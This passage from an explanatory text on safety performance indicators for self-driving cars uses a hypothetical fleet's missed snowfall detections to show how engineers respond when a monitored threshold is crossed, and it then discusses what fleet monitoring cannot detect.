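One SPI that Loba and colleagues suggest for the truck is the rate at which it fails to detect heavy snowfall. Dunmere also excludes snow, so it could use a similar indicator. Suppose it claims that its cars recognise at least 98% of the snowfalls they meet, and sets the threshold at 2% missed. Engineers check the cars' reports against roadside weather stations.

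1. **The threshold is crossed.** In December the cars meet snow 150 times and miss it nine times, which is 6%. If the true rate were 2% and the encounters were independent, nine or more misses would happen only 0.3% of the time. Several cars may have met the same shower, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.
2. **Managers restrict the service.** They keep the cars off the road whenever snow is forecast, without waiting for a diagnosis.
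3. **Engineers look for the cause.** If the stations had recorded snow on a hill while the streets below were merely wet, the indicator would be wrong and the claim could stand. Instead, the recordings show fine, dry snow at night, which the lidar software had filtered out as noise. The claim is false.
4. **They revise the claim.** The December record does support, with 95% confidence, a weaker claim that the cars recognise at least 85% of snowfalls. The engineers combine it with a new claim that forecasts give enough warning of 95% of snowfalls. If the two kinds of miss are independent, 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of snowfalls would escape both.
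5. **They trace the effects.** The operations claim, C4, now has to establish that staff can bring in 200 cars before the snow arrives. The new argument also needs evidence that forecasters and cars don't tend to miss the same light snow.
6. **They choose new indicators.** One is the number of cars still on the road when snow begins. The other is the share of snowfalls missed by both the forecast and the cars.

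If the engineers had simply raised the threshold to 7%, the warning would have disappeared and the cars would have kept driving in snow.

### What monitoring cannot detect

Dunmere could catch the missed snowfalls because the weather stations were independent of the cars. A car that does not recognise a closed lane may not record it, and if the car drives through without a collision, its log could look like that of an ordinary trip. Outside sources can record some of what the car misses. For example, cameras on the school bus in Austin recorded the Waymo car passing it.

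Engineers cannot attach a safety performance indicator (SPI) to a claim they never wrote, such as one about hand signals. General indicators such as hard braking or collisions might eventually reveal the gap, but only if it led to one of those events and somebody recognised the cause.

Some hazards are also too rare for monitoring to give an early warning. If a hazard occurs once per 10 million km, Dunmere's fleet would encounter it about once every 333 days. Until the first encounter, every indicator could stay within its threshold.
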